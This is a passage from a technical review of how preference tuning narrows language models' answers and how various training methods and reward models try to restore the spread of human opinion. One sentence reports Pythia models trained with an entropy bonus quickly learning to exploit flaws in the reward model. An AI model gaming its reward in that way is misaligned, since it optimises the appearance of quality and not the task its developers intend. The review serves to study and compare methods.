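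The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. Sixteen answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones on average, compared with about 1.8 for the final models. In the Think models' stories, the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Suppressing the reasoning text before the answer did little to restore variety and made the models less accurate. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, not in the format of its replies.

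In other models, preference tuning accounts for more of the lost variety. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers per question and measured the share of questions on which all ten fell into a single group. For Zephyr, which is built on Mistral-7B, this share was 0% in the base model, 1.5% after supervised tuning and 4.0% after DPO. But it was only 0.5% for Tulu 3, which was also trained with DPO.

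The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. DPO left Zephyr with 66% of the base model's entropy per token, so whole answers could converge even though many individual word choices remained open.

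### Whether other views remain available on request

A narrow default does less harm if users can still get a different view by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models can still offer that view on request after one-sided training. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one end, using supervised tuning on all three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

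Supervised tuning made the models choose the favored answer on nearly all new questions after only a small part of the first pass through the data. The preference carried over to topics absent from training and to free text, although the training used only multiple-choice questions. With more training or a weaker KL penalty, the models also became worse at answering from the opposite point of view when prompted to. This decline came later in free text, where some versions could still argue for an answer they no longer picked from a list.

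These results seem to count against the third view, that tuning changes a model's answers but preserves its information about people, because the models increasingly failed even when asked only which of two answers expressed a given point of view. However, Llama 3.1's failures by the end of supervised tuning look more like a fixed habit than missing knowledge. Dierking and colleagues count a question as recognized only if the model identifies the right answer for both points of view, so random guessing would succeed on about a quarter of the questions. Llama 3.1 scored near zero, which means it nearly always picked the same answer whichever point of view the prompt described.

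A second experiment supports this reading. A small amount of further tuning on recognition questions raised both recognition and instruction-following from near zero to over 90%, while the default answers mostly stayed the same. Dierking and colleagues caution that the two kinds of prompt were worded similarly, which may account for part of the recovery. The training was also more one-sided than real preference data, so the experiment shows what strong pressure can do, and commercial chatbots may have lost much less.

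### The preference for familiar text

The theoretical accounts of collapse blame the training objective. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to the preference data instead. They argue that annotators have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text, which fits psychological findings that people like what they have met before and trust text that is easy to process. Their model of the reward is

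r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, the base model's log probability stands in for familiarity, and α measures the strength of the bias.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Among the dataset's 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer whose advantage in familiarity was one standard deviation above average was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than one whose advantage was one standard deviation below.

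Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal tuned model gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Among equally useful answers, tuning raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7, so an answer that the base model gives twice as often as another would be given about 100 times as often after tuning. A perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this, because the bias is in the choices it has to predict.

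But the example overstates what the data support. The estimate of α comes from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, α has to be divided by 100, and the power falls from 6.7 to 1.06. Typicality bias of this size could considerably reduce variety in very short answers but would hardly affect a story. Equally correct answers may also differ in usefulness. Familiar phrasing may be clearer, in which case part of α measures quality rather than bias.

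Typicality bias isn't an error when the goal is to predict human choices. If 60% of people pick an answer because it sounds familiar, the correct prediction is still 60%.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no training. The user asks once for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke five times. They reason that a narrowed model gives its most typical response to every request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. They prove that such a list could reproduce the base model's distribution, but they don't prove that a model will write a list that does.

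The table compares three ways of getting answers. The variety scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over several models. People rated how different two texts were on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Task | Measure | One answer per request | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Variety score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Variety score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
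| | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Variety score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Most of the improvement in the automatic score came from asking for several answers at once, and the probabilities added less. In the human ratings, this was true only for jokes. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, and the method recovered about two thirds of a base model's variety.

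The probabilities seem to matter less when the task is to list known answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions. Also asking for probabilities raised the coverage of possible answers from 92.4% to 93.8% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

Most of these tests measure variety without checking whether different answers appear in the right proportions. *Verbalized Sampling* includes an exception, a simulation of dialogues in which one person asks another to donate to a charity. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of simulated donations closer to that of real participants' donations than ordinary prompting did. GPT-4.1 with this method did about as well as a smaller model trained on the real dialogues.

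### Models that are too varied

Skobelev and colleagues dispute that models are always too narrow. They measure variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They then divide the model's collision probability by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, or over-dispersed. For example, if people split 70/30 between two answers, two people's answers match 58% of the time. If a model splits 95/5, two of its answers match 90.5% of the time, so its ratio is 1.56.

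Skobelev and colleagues tested four tuned models with two to four billion parameters on three large opinion surveys, using prompts that each described a demographic group. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. The same models also wrote solutions to programming problems, which the researchers compared by code structure. The median ratios for these solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with the two Gemma models too narrow and the two Qwen models too varied.

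The programming result is weaker evidence of over-dispersion than it appears. The human programs were all accepted solutions, but the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the extra variety in the Qwen models' programs may come from mistakes.

Further supervised tuning on human answers corrected both kinds of error. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Smaller amounts could make matters worse, and Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 before it came down. Skobelev and colleagues explain the eventual improvement with the bound

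|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the human distribution, q the model's, and C the collision probability. Log loss is lowest when the divergence on the right is zero. A model that has fully learned the human distribution must therefore also have the right amount of variety.

### Why variety is not calibration

A model can have the right amount of variety in the wrong proportions, so the reverse of that result doesn't hold. Suppose 50% of people choose answer A, 30% B and 20% C, while a model produces A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%. Its collision ratio is 1 and its entropy matches the human entropy, but its total variation distance from the human answers is 0.30. The survey results of Skobelev and colleagues are also medians over thousands of combinations of question and group, so the median could be 1 even if many cases are too narrow and just as many are too varied.

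A model with less varied answers may have lost only answers that nobody wanted. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on six tasks with verifiable answers by measuring variety among all answers and among only the correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained when only correct answers were counted. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another, where tuning had mostly removed different kinds of wrong answers.

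No such check exists for questions of value. On prompts from PRISM, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their measures which perspectives disappeared. On stories, both tuned lines lost 63% of their variety, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Adding randomness alone doesn't restore the missing answers in the right proportions. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by two ways a model can misallocate probability. The model can give too much probability to a few acceptable continuations (a failure of shape calibration), or it can rank unacceptable continuations above acceptable ones (a failure of order calibration).

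Raising the temperature is a poor remedy for the first failure. Suppose a model gives one acceptable word a probability of 90%, nine other acceptable words 1% each, and 10,000 unacceptable words 0.0001% each, or 1% in total. At a temperature of 2, the unacceptable words get 84% in total. The nine less likely acceptable words, which the higher temperature was meant to make more likely, fall from 9% in total to below 8%.

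The alternative is to cut off the bottom of the ranking, which works only if the acceptable words are at the top. They were at the top when Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, so keeping exactly as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones made full variety possible without any wrong answers. The model's only error was to distribute the probability badly. But ordinary cutoffs aren't based on the number of valid candidates, so they kept too few tokens or too many.

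In open-ended writing, acceptable and unacceptable continuations were mixed throughout the ranking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues built a filter that allowed only acceptable tokens in the first two steps of an answer. Answers scored 0.40 for variety with this filter, 0.33 with the best ordinary cutoff, and 0.25 with no filter. The losses also compound as a text gets longer. If each of ten steps preserves 80% of the acceptable continuations, 11% of the possible texts remain.

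They treat variety as full when all valid answers are equally likely. That is right for naming a random state but wrong for opinions, unless people happen to be evenly divided among the answers.

### What repeated samples can reveal about uncertainty

Lost variety also makes agreement among repeated answers a poor measure of a model's confidence. In the main experiment in *The Alignment Tax*, all ten answers fell into a single group on 40% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions. Measured disagreement on those questions is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones and its AUROC is 0.5. The average entropy of the model's token probabilities, which requires only one answer, still reached an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions, so the probabilities retained a little information about uncertainty.

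The 40% figure depends heavily on how one groups the answers. Liu obtained it by comparing wording, while grouping by embeddings gave 79%. The difference may arise because embeddings can place opposite answers close together when their wording is similar. The problem also varies between models. In a separate comparison, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group was 28.5% for the tuned version of Qwen3-14B and 1.0% for its base version, but only 5.5% for a tuned Llama model and 1.0% for a tuned Mistral model. In the main experiment, 38% of questions still had a single group after the temperature was raised to 1.5.

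Repeated samples don't show disagreement among people any better. When tuning turns a 60/40 split into 98/2, there is a more than 80% chance that ten samples will all give the same answer, as they would if everyone agreed.

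## Training a model to keep the spread of human answers

Raising the temperature spreads out a finished model's answers but doesn't put them in the right proportions. Developers can do more by changing the training. They can alter the penalty in preference tuning so that the optimal probability of each answer is the share of people who choose it, train the model on many people's varied answers, or try to preserve the variety that a base model already has.

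### Matching the reward model's predictions

Xiao and colleagues looked for a training objective that would make the optimal model reproduce the choice shares its reward model predicts. Their method, preference matching, drops the KL penalty and adds a bonus R(π) to each answer's reward r, where π is the probability the model gives that answer. Training maximizes the average of r + R(π).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This means that r + R(π) + π · R′(π) has the same value for every answer. Choice shares require π to be proportional to exp(r), so that r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this for r gives

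R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The last two terms have no effect, because C₁ raises every answer's score equally and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of answers, which is constant. The bonus therefore has to be −log π, whose average is the entropy. For a 70/30 split with scores of 0.85 and 0, the score plus the bonus is about 1.2 for both answers (0.85 − ln 0.7 and 0 − ln 0.3), so training does not push the model away from 70/30.

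In practice this objective can produce gibberish. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Suppose a trillion of them are sensible answers with equal scores. The other strings would together get most of the probability unless they scored at least 80 points lower. For comparison, a 70/30 preference corresponds to a difference of only 0.85. Reward models are also unreliable on strings unlike anything in their training data. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens at each step. For OPT-1.3B it was about 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with ordinary RLHF. Llama-2-7B was much less affected, at 7.15 with preference matching and 5.48 with ordinary RLHF.

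Other experiments suggest that an entropy bonus can't replace the reference model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts. They divided the bonus by the length of the answer, because a model could otherwise earn a larger bonus by writing more. At a learning rate where ordinary RLHF was stable, every model quickly learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. A lower learning rate stabilized the smallest model, but that model did just as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point.

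Xiao and colleagues solve this with a conditional version, which keeps the bonus −log π where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and uses the ordinary penalty, −log(π/π_ref), elsewhere. They prove that the optimal model then matches the choice shares among all answers above the threshold.

The proof concerns complete answers, but the experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A 200-token answer almost never has a probability that high, so the thresholds presumably applied to single tokens. If so, the match is no longer exact, because the optimum also multiplies each answer's probability by the reference probabilities of any of its tokens that fall below the threshold. An answer with one such token, at a reference probability of 5%, would be 20 times less likely than an equally popular answer with none.

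To test the method, Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt and computed how the tuned model divided its probability between them. They measured the KL divergence between this split and the reward model's prediction. Conditional preference matching reduced the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The table gives details for OPT with a threshold of 0.5. In these experiments, β divides the reward model's scores.

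| OPT-1.3B | Ordinary RLHF, β = 0.1 | Preference matching, β = 0.1 | Ordinary RLHF, β = 1 | Preference matching, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from reward model | 1.16 | 0.68 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| Average length in tokens | 110 | 229 | 89 | 241 |
| Perplexity | 6.81 | 7.08 | 6.64 | 6.78 |
| Entropy | 1.85 | 1.71 | 1.84 | 1.57 |

The larger improvement for OPT is less relevant to choice shares. With β at 0.1, dividing the scores by β turns a predicted 80/20 split into odds of about a million to one, and the model is trained to match those odds. Xiao and colleagues justify the division by suggesting that the rescaled scores may be closer to people's true preferences. With β at 1, where the target is the reward model's own prediction, the divergence fell by 24%.

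The remaining divergences are large. Giving both answers in every pair a probability of 50% would produce an average divergence of only 0.31 if the reward model's predicted shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Differences in length between the two answers may explain much of the divergence.

Preference matching also more than doubled the length of OPT's answers, as one would expect if each additional token adds a bonus to the reward. Entropy fell, although the method is meant to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the conditional version concentrates the model on answers above the threshold. They call their way of identifying natural text somewhat arbitrary.

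### Separate weights for variety and the reference model

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, keeps the reference model but weakens its influence. It gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights:

average of r(x, y) + α · H(π) + β · (average of log π_ref(y | x))

Here α is the weight on entropy and β the weight on staying close to the reference model. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary penalty. If a share p of people prefer A to B, the optimal odds are

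π*(A)/π*(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))^(β/α) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

The exponent on the human odds now depends only on α. Suppose people divide 80/20, α is 1, β is 0.1, and the reference model favors the majority's answer by 9 to 1. The reference odds shrink to 9 to the power 0.1, or 1.25, and the human odds stay at 4. The product is 4.98, so the model gives the majority's answer 83% of the time. That is close to the choice share but still tilted towards the reference model. The table shows other cases with the same human split and β at 0.1:

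| α | Reference favors the majority 9 to 1 | Reference is even | Reference favors the minority 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | over 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| 0.2 | 99.97% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| 1 | 83% | 80% | 76% |

The tilt grows as the reference odds become more lopsided. When those odds are 10,000 to 1 in favor of the majority's answer, the model with α at 1 gives that answer 91% of the time. Odds of that size are common between individual strings, so the tilt could be large for long answers.

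Like DPO, the method can learn directly from comparisons. Its loss for one comparison is

−log σ( α · log(π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)) − β · log(π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Slocum and colleagues call the ratio α/β a global temperature, because raising each answer's probability under the DPO optimum to the power β/α, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives the optimal model. Ordinary temperature scaling flattens the distribution at each token, which can make a garbled answer more likely than a good one. Global temperature scaling flattens the distribution over complete answers and keeps them in the same order from most to least likely.

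They tuned Mistral-7B on Anthropic's comparisons, generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, and paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. In all nine pairings, Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature. In six of the nine, it also beat every other alternative they tried, including methods that cut off unlikely tokens. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, DPO tended to reuse the same name and family relationship. A global temperature of 2 varied these details and rarely damaged the text.

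The extra variety helped with mathematics only when problems were hard and the model had many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, DPO found a correct solution within 128 attempts 49% of the time. Raising the token temperature to 1.1 increased this to 54%, and a global temperature of 1.1 increased it to 58%. But with one attempt at the easiest problems, DPO solved 34% and the model with the global temperature solved 24%. With unlikely tokens also filtered out, DPO was the best method on the hard grade-school problems.

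Higher global temperatures also improved calibration on two multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge. DPO raised the calibration error, but higher global temperatures gave a lower error than the model had before preference tuning, with accuracy similar to DPO's or slightly better.

But these results came mostly from settings far from proportional representation. With β at 0.1, a global temperature of 2 makes α 0.2, and the table shows that the model would ideally still give the majority's answer 99.9% of the time. At a temperature of 1.1, it would be nearly as one-sided as DPO. Slocum and colleagues tested values of α up to 1.1, slightly past the proportional setting. Answers at that end of the range were rarely nonsense, but their quality declined. The researchers got the best results at intermediate values of α, and they suggest that exaggerating the majority somewhat helps because it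 filters out annotators' random errors.

They also tested political variety by asking for 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass questionnaire. The responses varied more at a global temperature of 2 than with DPO. But they didn't compare the distribution of responses with people's, so the test doesn't show whether the more varied responses matched public opinion better.

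### Training on many people's answers

Training a model with log loss on individual people's answers should move its probabilities towards the share of people who choose each answer, without a reward model. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Some tasks are surveys and ratings on which people differ, while others are collections of interchangeable texts, random draws from a known distribution, or problems that require reasoning under uncertainty. Much of the data consists of several answers from the same person.

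For each training sequence, the algorithm picks a task and shuffles its examples. The sequence starts with a description of the task, followed by the examples. Each example has an output, such as a survey answer, and sometimes an input, such as the question. The loss counts only the outputs and the marker that ends each one. In one sequence out of five, the algorithm leaves out the description and doesn't count the first output, since the model would have nothing to predict it from. Training makes a single pass through about 39,000 sequences.

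The first output teaches the model to match a distribution, because the model has only the description and perhaps a question to go on. If 70% of people who fit the description answer A, the average loss is 0.61 when the model gives A a probability of 70% and 0.93 when it gives A 95%. Later outputs teach the model to adjust its predictions, such as after seeing several answers from the same person. Training for a single pass through the data matters because a model that saw the same answers repeatedly could memorize them instead of learning what share of people give each answer.

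Sorensen and colleagues tuned base models from three families and compared them with the base models and with the developers' own tuned versions. They used seven datasets from sources that weren't in the training data. For each question they computed the probability of every valid answer, rescaled these to sum to one, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution. These are the results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3:

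| Dataset | Base | Ordinary tuning | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.126 | 0.347 | 0.083 |
| Preferences among books | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.051 |
| Film reviews | 0.032 | 0.134 | 0.032 |
| Political opinions (Habermas) | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Number-guessing game | 0.049 | 0.138 | 0.051 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |

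Spectrum Tuning reduced the divergence in 10 of the 21 comparisons with base models across all three families, made no significant difference in 10 and increased it in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, it lowered Llama 3.1's divergence from 0.108 to 0.091 but left Qwen3's almost unchanged, at 0.090 compared with 0.088. The average divergence over all models and datasets was 0.083 for base models, 0.228 after ordinary tuning and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. The method's main benefit is therefore avoiding the damage that ordinary tuning does. Its improvement over base models is much smaller, although Sorensen and colleagues believe that no earlier method had improved on them at all.

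However, these figures compare only the probabilities that models assign to answers, and ordinary tuned models usually do much better when asked to state percentages. The experiments therefore don't show that Spectrum Tuning estimates opinion better than an ordinary chatbot's stated percentages do. Spectrum Tuning should still help when someone needs realistic individual answers.

Spectrum Tuning also raised the share of probability that base models put on valid answers from about half to over 90%, close to the share for ordinary tuned models. Base models put so little there because many other continuations of the prompt are possible. The rescaling removes this difference from the divergences in the table.

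Spectrum Tuning also improved calibration on predictions of individual answers, and had the lowest calibration error of the three versions in 9 of 15 comparisons. When Gemma predicted how particular people answered the World Values Survey, the error was 0.015 in the base model, 0.223 after ordinary tuning and 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning. Accuracy was almost the same in all three versions, between 40% and 43%.

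Further experiments show which parts of the training matter:

| Change to Spectrum Tuning | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.069 |
| Count only the first output | 0.067 |
| Count only the last output | 0.103 |
| Use a tenth of the data | 0.086 |
| Use the same small amount of data from knowledge and skill tasks | 0.111 |
| Start from the ordinary tuned model | 0.069 |

Counting only the first output is enough to match a distribution, as the loss calculation would suggest. The amount of data also matters. With a tenth of it, the model was no better than the base model. In the last row, models that started from ordinary tuned weights matched the target distributions equally well. They should have done worse if preference tuning irreversibly destroyed information about people. However, the new data could have taught them some of this information again, so the result doesn't prove that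 it had survived.

Spectrum Tuning improved variety as well as distributional alignment. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, Gemma's tuned version produced 6 different valid answers in 100 attempts when given only a description, while Gemma with Spectrum Tuning produced 40. For Llama 3.1, the number rose from 24 to 37.

Spectrum Tuning produces a weaker assistant than ordinary tuning does. Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than ordinary tuned models on tests of general ability, and about as well as the base models. They could imitate a chat from a description and a few examples, but they often ignored instructions such as "In five words". Human judges rated responses to two sets of 100 open-ended prompts. On one set, Spectrum Tuning gave more responses that were both distinct and acceptable than the base model or the ordinary tuned model did. On the other, which included more prompts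 with exact requirements, it did no better than the base model.

### Training directly on recorded shares

If a survey records the share of people who chose each option, a model can be trained directly on those shares. Jo (2026) did this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* with a tuned one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The loss is −Σ P · log Q, where P is an option's share in the survey and Q is the model's probability for that option's letter. This equals the average log loss over all respondents, so it has the same optimum as training on each person's answer separately.

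On unseen questions from OpinionQA, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Applying a single temperature, fitted to the training data, to the original model reduced it to 0.17. Even choosing the best temperature for each question, which requires knowing the distribution of human answers in advance, reduced it only to 0.11, probably because the original model often ranked the options in the wrong order. Pew surveys contain series of similarly worded questions, so some unseen questions may closely resemble training questions.

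Open-ended questions were harder. Jo used questions from the quiz show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people questions such as what they read besides books. Training reduced the average total variation distance on new questions by 0.07, to 0.67. On a fifth of them, none of the model's answers matched any that people gave, even after training. The model also lost its creative abilities, so training on short quiz answers can change how a model responds to unrelated requests.

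### Preserving the topics of pretraining

Another approach is to prevent tuning from narrowing the model's answers. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate what an answer is about from how the model writes it. Their annotations are short tags that describe a text's topic, setting, characters and similar features. Another language model writes these tags, so they are not human judgments.

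During pretraining, each passage follows its tags, so the model learns to predict tags as well as text. In supervised tuning, each example contains a prompt, then the tags of a good response, then the response, but the loss counts only the response. The model thus learns to write a good response for given tags without being trained to prefer the tags that are common in the tuning data. In use, the finished model first generates tags and then a response that fits them.

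The table shows the variety of stories, measured as the average entropy of features such as genre, location and the main character's name:

| Parameters | Base | Ordinary supervised tuning | Tuning with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

The tags prevented 73% of the loss in the smallest model, 56% in the middle one and about 85% in the largest. Average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of those after ordinary tuning. Both the tags in pretraining and the tags written before each response were necessary. When the largest model did not write tags before responding, its entropy was only 7.01.

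Springer and colleagues didn't include preference tuning, so it's unclear whether the tags would still work after it. The method also preserves how often topics appear in the pretraining text, which may differ from the share of people who prefer each option. If the tags recorded which drink an answer recommends, the model would suggest tea about as often as similar web pages do, regardless of how many people prefer tea.

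*PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human responses as the reference during preference tuning. It groups them by language, type of conversation, type of response and length, and keeps the model close to the group that fits the current request. The paper reports more natural responses in English and Chinese, with competitive usefulness. The method targets how people write in a given situation, and again not the share who hold each opinion.

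### What the methods need and what they match

| Method | Data it needs | What its probabilities should match | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | Comparisons of answers | The reward model's predicted choices | 7 billion parameters |
| Soft Preference Learning | Comparisons of answers | The annotators' choices if α is 1, with some pull from the reference model | 7 billion |
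| Spectrum Tuning | Individual answers to many tasks, with descriptions | The population or process in the description | 14 billion |
| Training on shares | Survey results | The population surveyed | 1 billion |
| Training with tags | Pretraining text with machine-written tags | The mix of topics in that text | 2.5 billion |

None of these experiments involved a large commercial assistant. Xiao and colleagues expect preference matching to work better in larger models, since RLHF does, but they lacked the computing power to test this. Tagging would be the hardest of these methods to add to an existing assistant because it requires changing pretraining.

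The two methods that use comparisons are the easiest to fit into current preference tuning, but they share its limits. They can match only the choices of the people or models that judged the comparisons, and only if Bradley–Terry scores fit those choices.

Spectrum Tuning is the most promising of these methods for predicting human judgment. It doesn't assume that a single set of scores describes everyone, and the prompt can describe a different population each time. Sorensen and colleagues tested it on new datasets, whereas neither method based on comparisons has been tested against the distribution of opinion in a population. But a model that samples from that distribution will often give answers other than the best one. Sorensen and colleagues think that matching the distribution and giving the best answer may conflict so strongly that developers will need a separate model for each. Developers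 would then have to choose between the models for each task or combine them when generating an answer.

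## Reward models and automated judges that predict disagreement

Developers could leave an assistant's answers concentrated and get predictions of human judgment from a different model. Training already uses two such models, the reward model and, in many projects, a language model judge that compares two answers in place of a person.

One score per answer is enough to represent how people split between two answers. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a Bradley–Terry reward model fits this by scoring A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the same gap fits two different populations. In one, 60% of people firmly want A and 40% firmly want B, so an assistant that always gives A gives two users in five the answer they don't want. In the other, everyone finds the answers about equally good and picks A six times in ten, so hardly anyone minds which one they get. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026)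 point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores, which is also how it expresses indifference.

The vote can also hide the difference. Flanigan and Si argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) that one person may hold several priorities about how an automated system should behave, and so may be unable to choose decisively between two options.

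### Calibration against votes

Published calibration figures for reward models often measure agreement with an answer key rather than with how people's votes split. *WildReward* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of only 2.76%, but on a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as correct, and after fitting a correction on half of that benchmark. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) similarly measures the calibration of reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard by how often the top-scored of four responses is correct. It finds that well-calibrated models also tend to be accurate. A model calibrated to an answer key could correctly assign 99% to the better answer even if people split 70/30 on that pair.

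Zhang and colleagues argue in *Diverging Preferences* that a reward model should give two answers equal or similar scores when annotators disagree about which is better. They found that standard reward models instead score one answer clearly higher.

One cause is training on majority verdicts, which treat a divided vote as unanimous. A soft label instead records the fraction p of annotators who preferred response A, and the loss becomes −p · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) · log σ(r_B − r_A), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses.

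Fang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on datasets with several votes per pair. The table shows results on PPE-P, a separate benchmark of people's choices between chatbot answers. The last two rows in each group of the table are for methods explained below. Always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Training data | Method | Choices predicted correctly | Brier score |
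|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Majority labels | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| | Soft labels | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| | Mean and variance | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| | Mean and variance, with anchors | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority labels | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| | Soft labels | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| | Mean and variance | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| | Mean and variance, with anchors | 61.4% | 0.246 |

With majority labels, the reward model picked the preferred answer more often than chance, but it was so overconfident that its percentages were worse than uninformative predictions. Soft labels helped on both datasets but solved the problem on only one. The test pairs came from a different source than the training pairs, so these scores also reflect any failure to generalize between sources.

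### Scores with a spread

To separate division from indifference, a reward model can give each answer a mean score r and a standard deviation s. It treats one person's opinion of the answer as a draw from that normal distribution. The predicted share is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A near-even split can now come from two similar means, or from distant means with a large spread.

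Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. The formula gives 76% for means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, and also for means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same factor, or shifting all means by the same amount, leaves every predicted share unchanged. When they trained such a model on comparisons only, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information.

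Their remedy is a pair of anchors, two fixed thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ on the scale of opinion. For each answer, extra labels record whether it clears each threshold. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of clearing them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the matching points on the standard normal curve, so that Φ(z) = q. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

One threshold would give only one equation for two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose there are two thresholds, at −1 and 1. If 84% of people place an answer above the lower threshold and 50% place it above the higher one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. If 98% place a second answer above the lower threshold and 50% place it above the higher one, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 1. Half of the people think highly of each answer, but 16% think badly of the first, compared with 2% for the second.

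The proof holds if the anchor labels come from people. In the experiments, Fang and colleagues made these labels by applying a low and a high cutoff to each answer's score from an existing reward model or a DeepSeek judge. The learned spread may reflect how hard it is to predict another model's score rather than how much people differ. The anchor labels also add information from the scoring model about the quality of answers. This could explain the higher accuracy on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers. For the model trained on MultiPref, adding anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy there from 71.7% with soft labels alone to 80.4%. The same anchored model was slightly worse at predicting people's choices than the one trained on soft labels alone.

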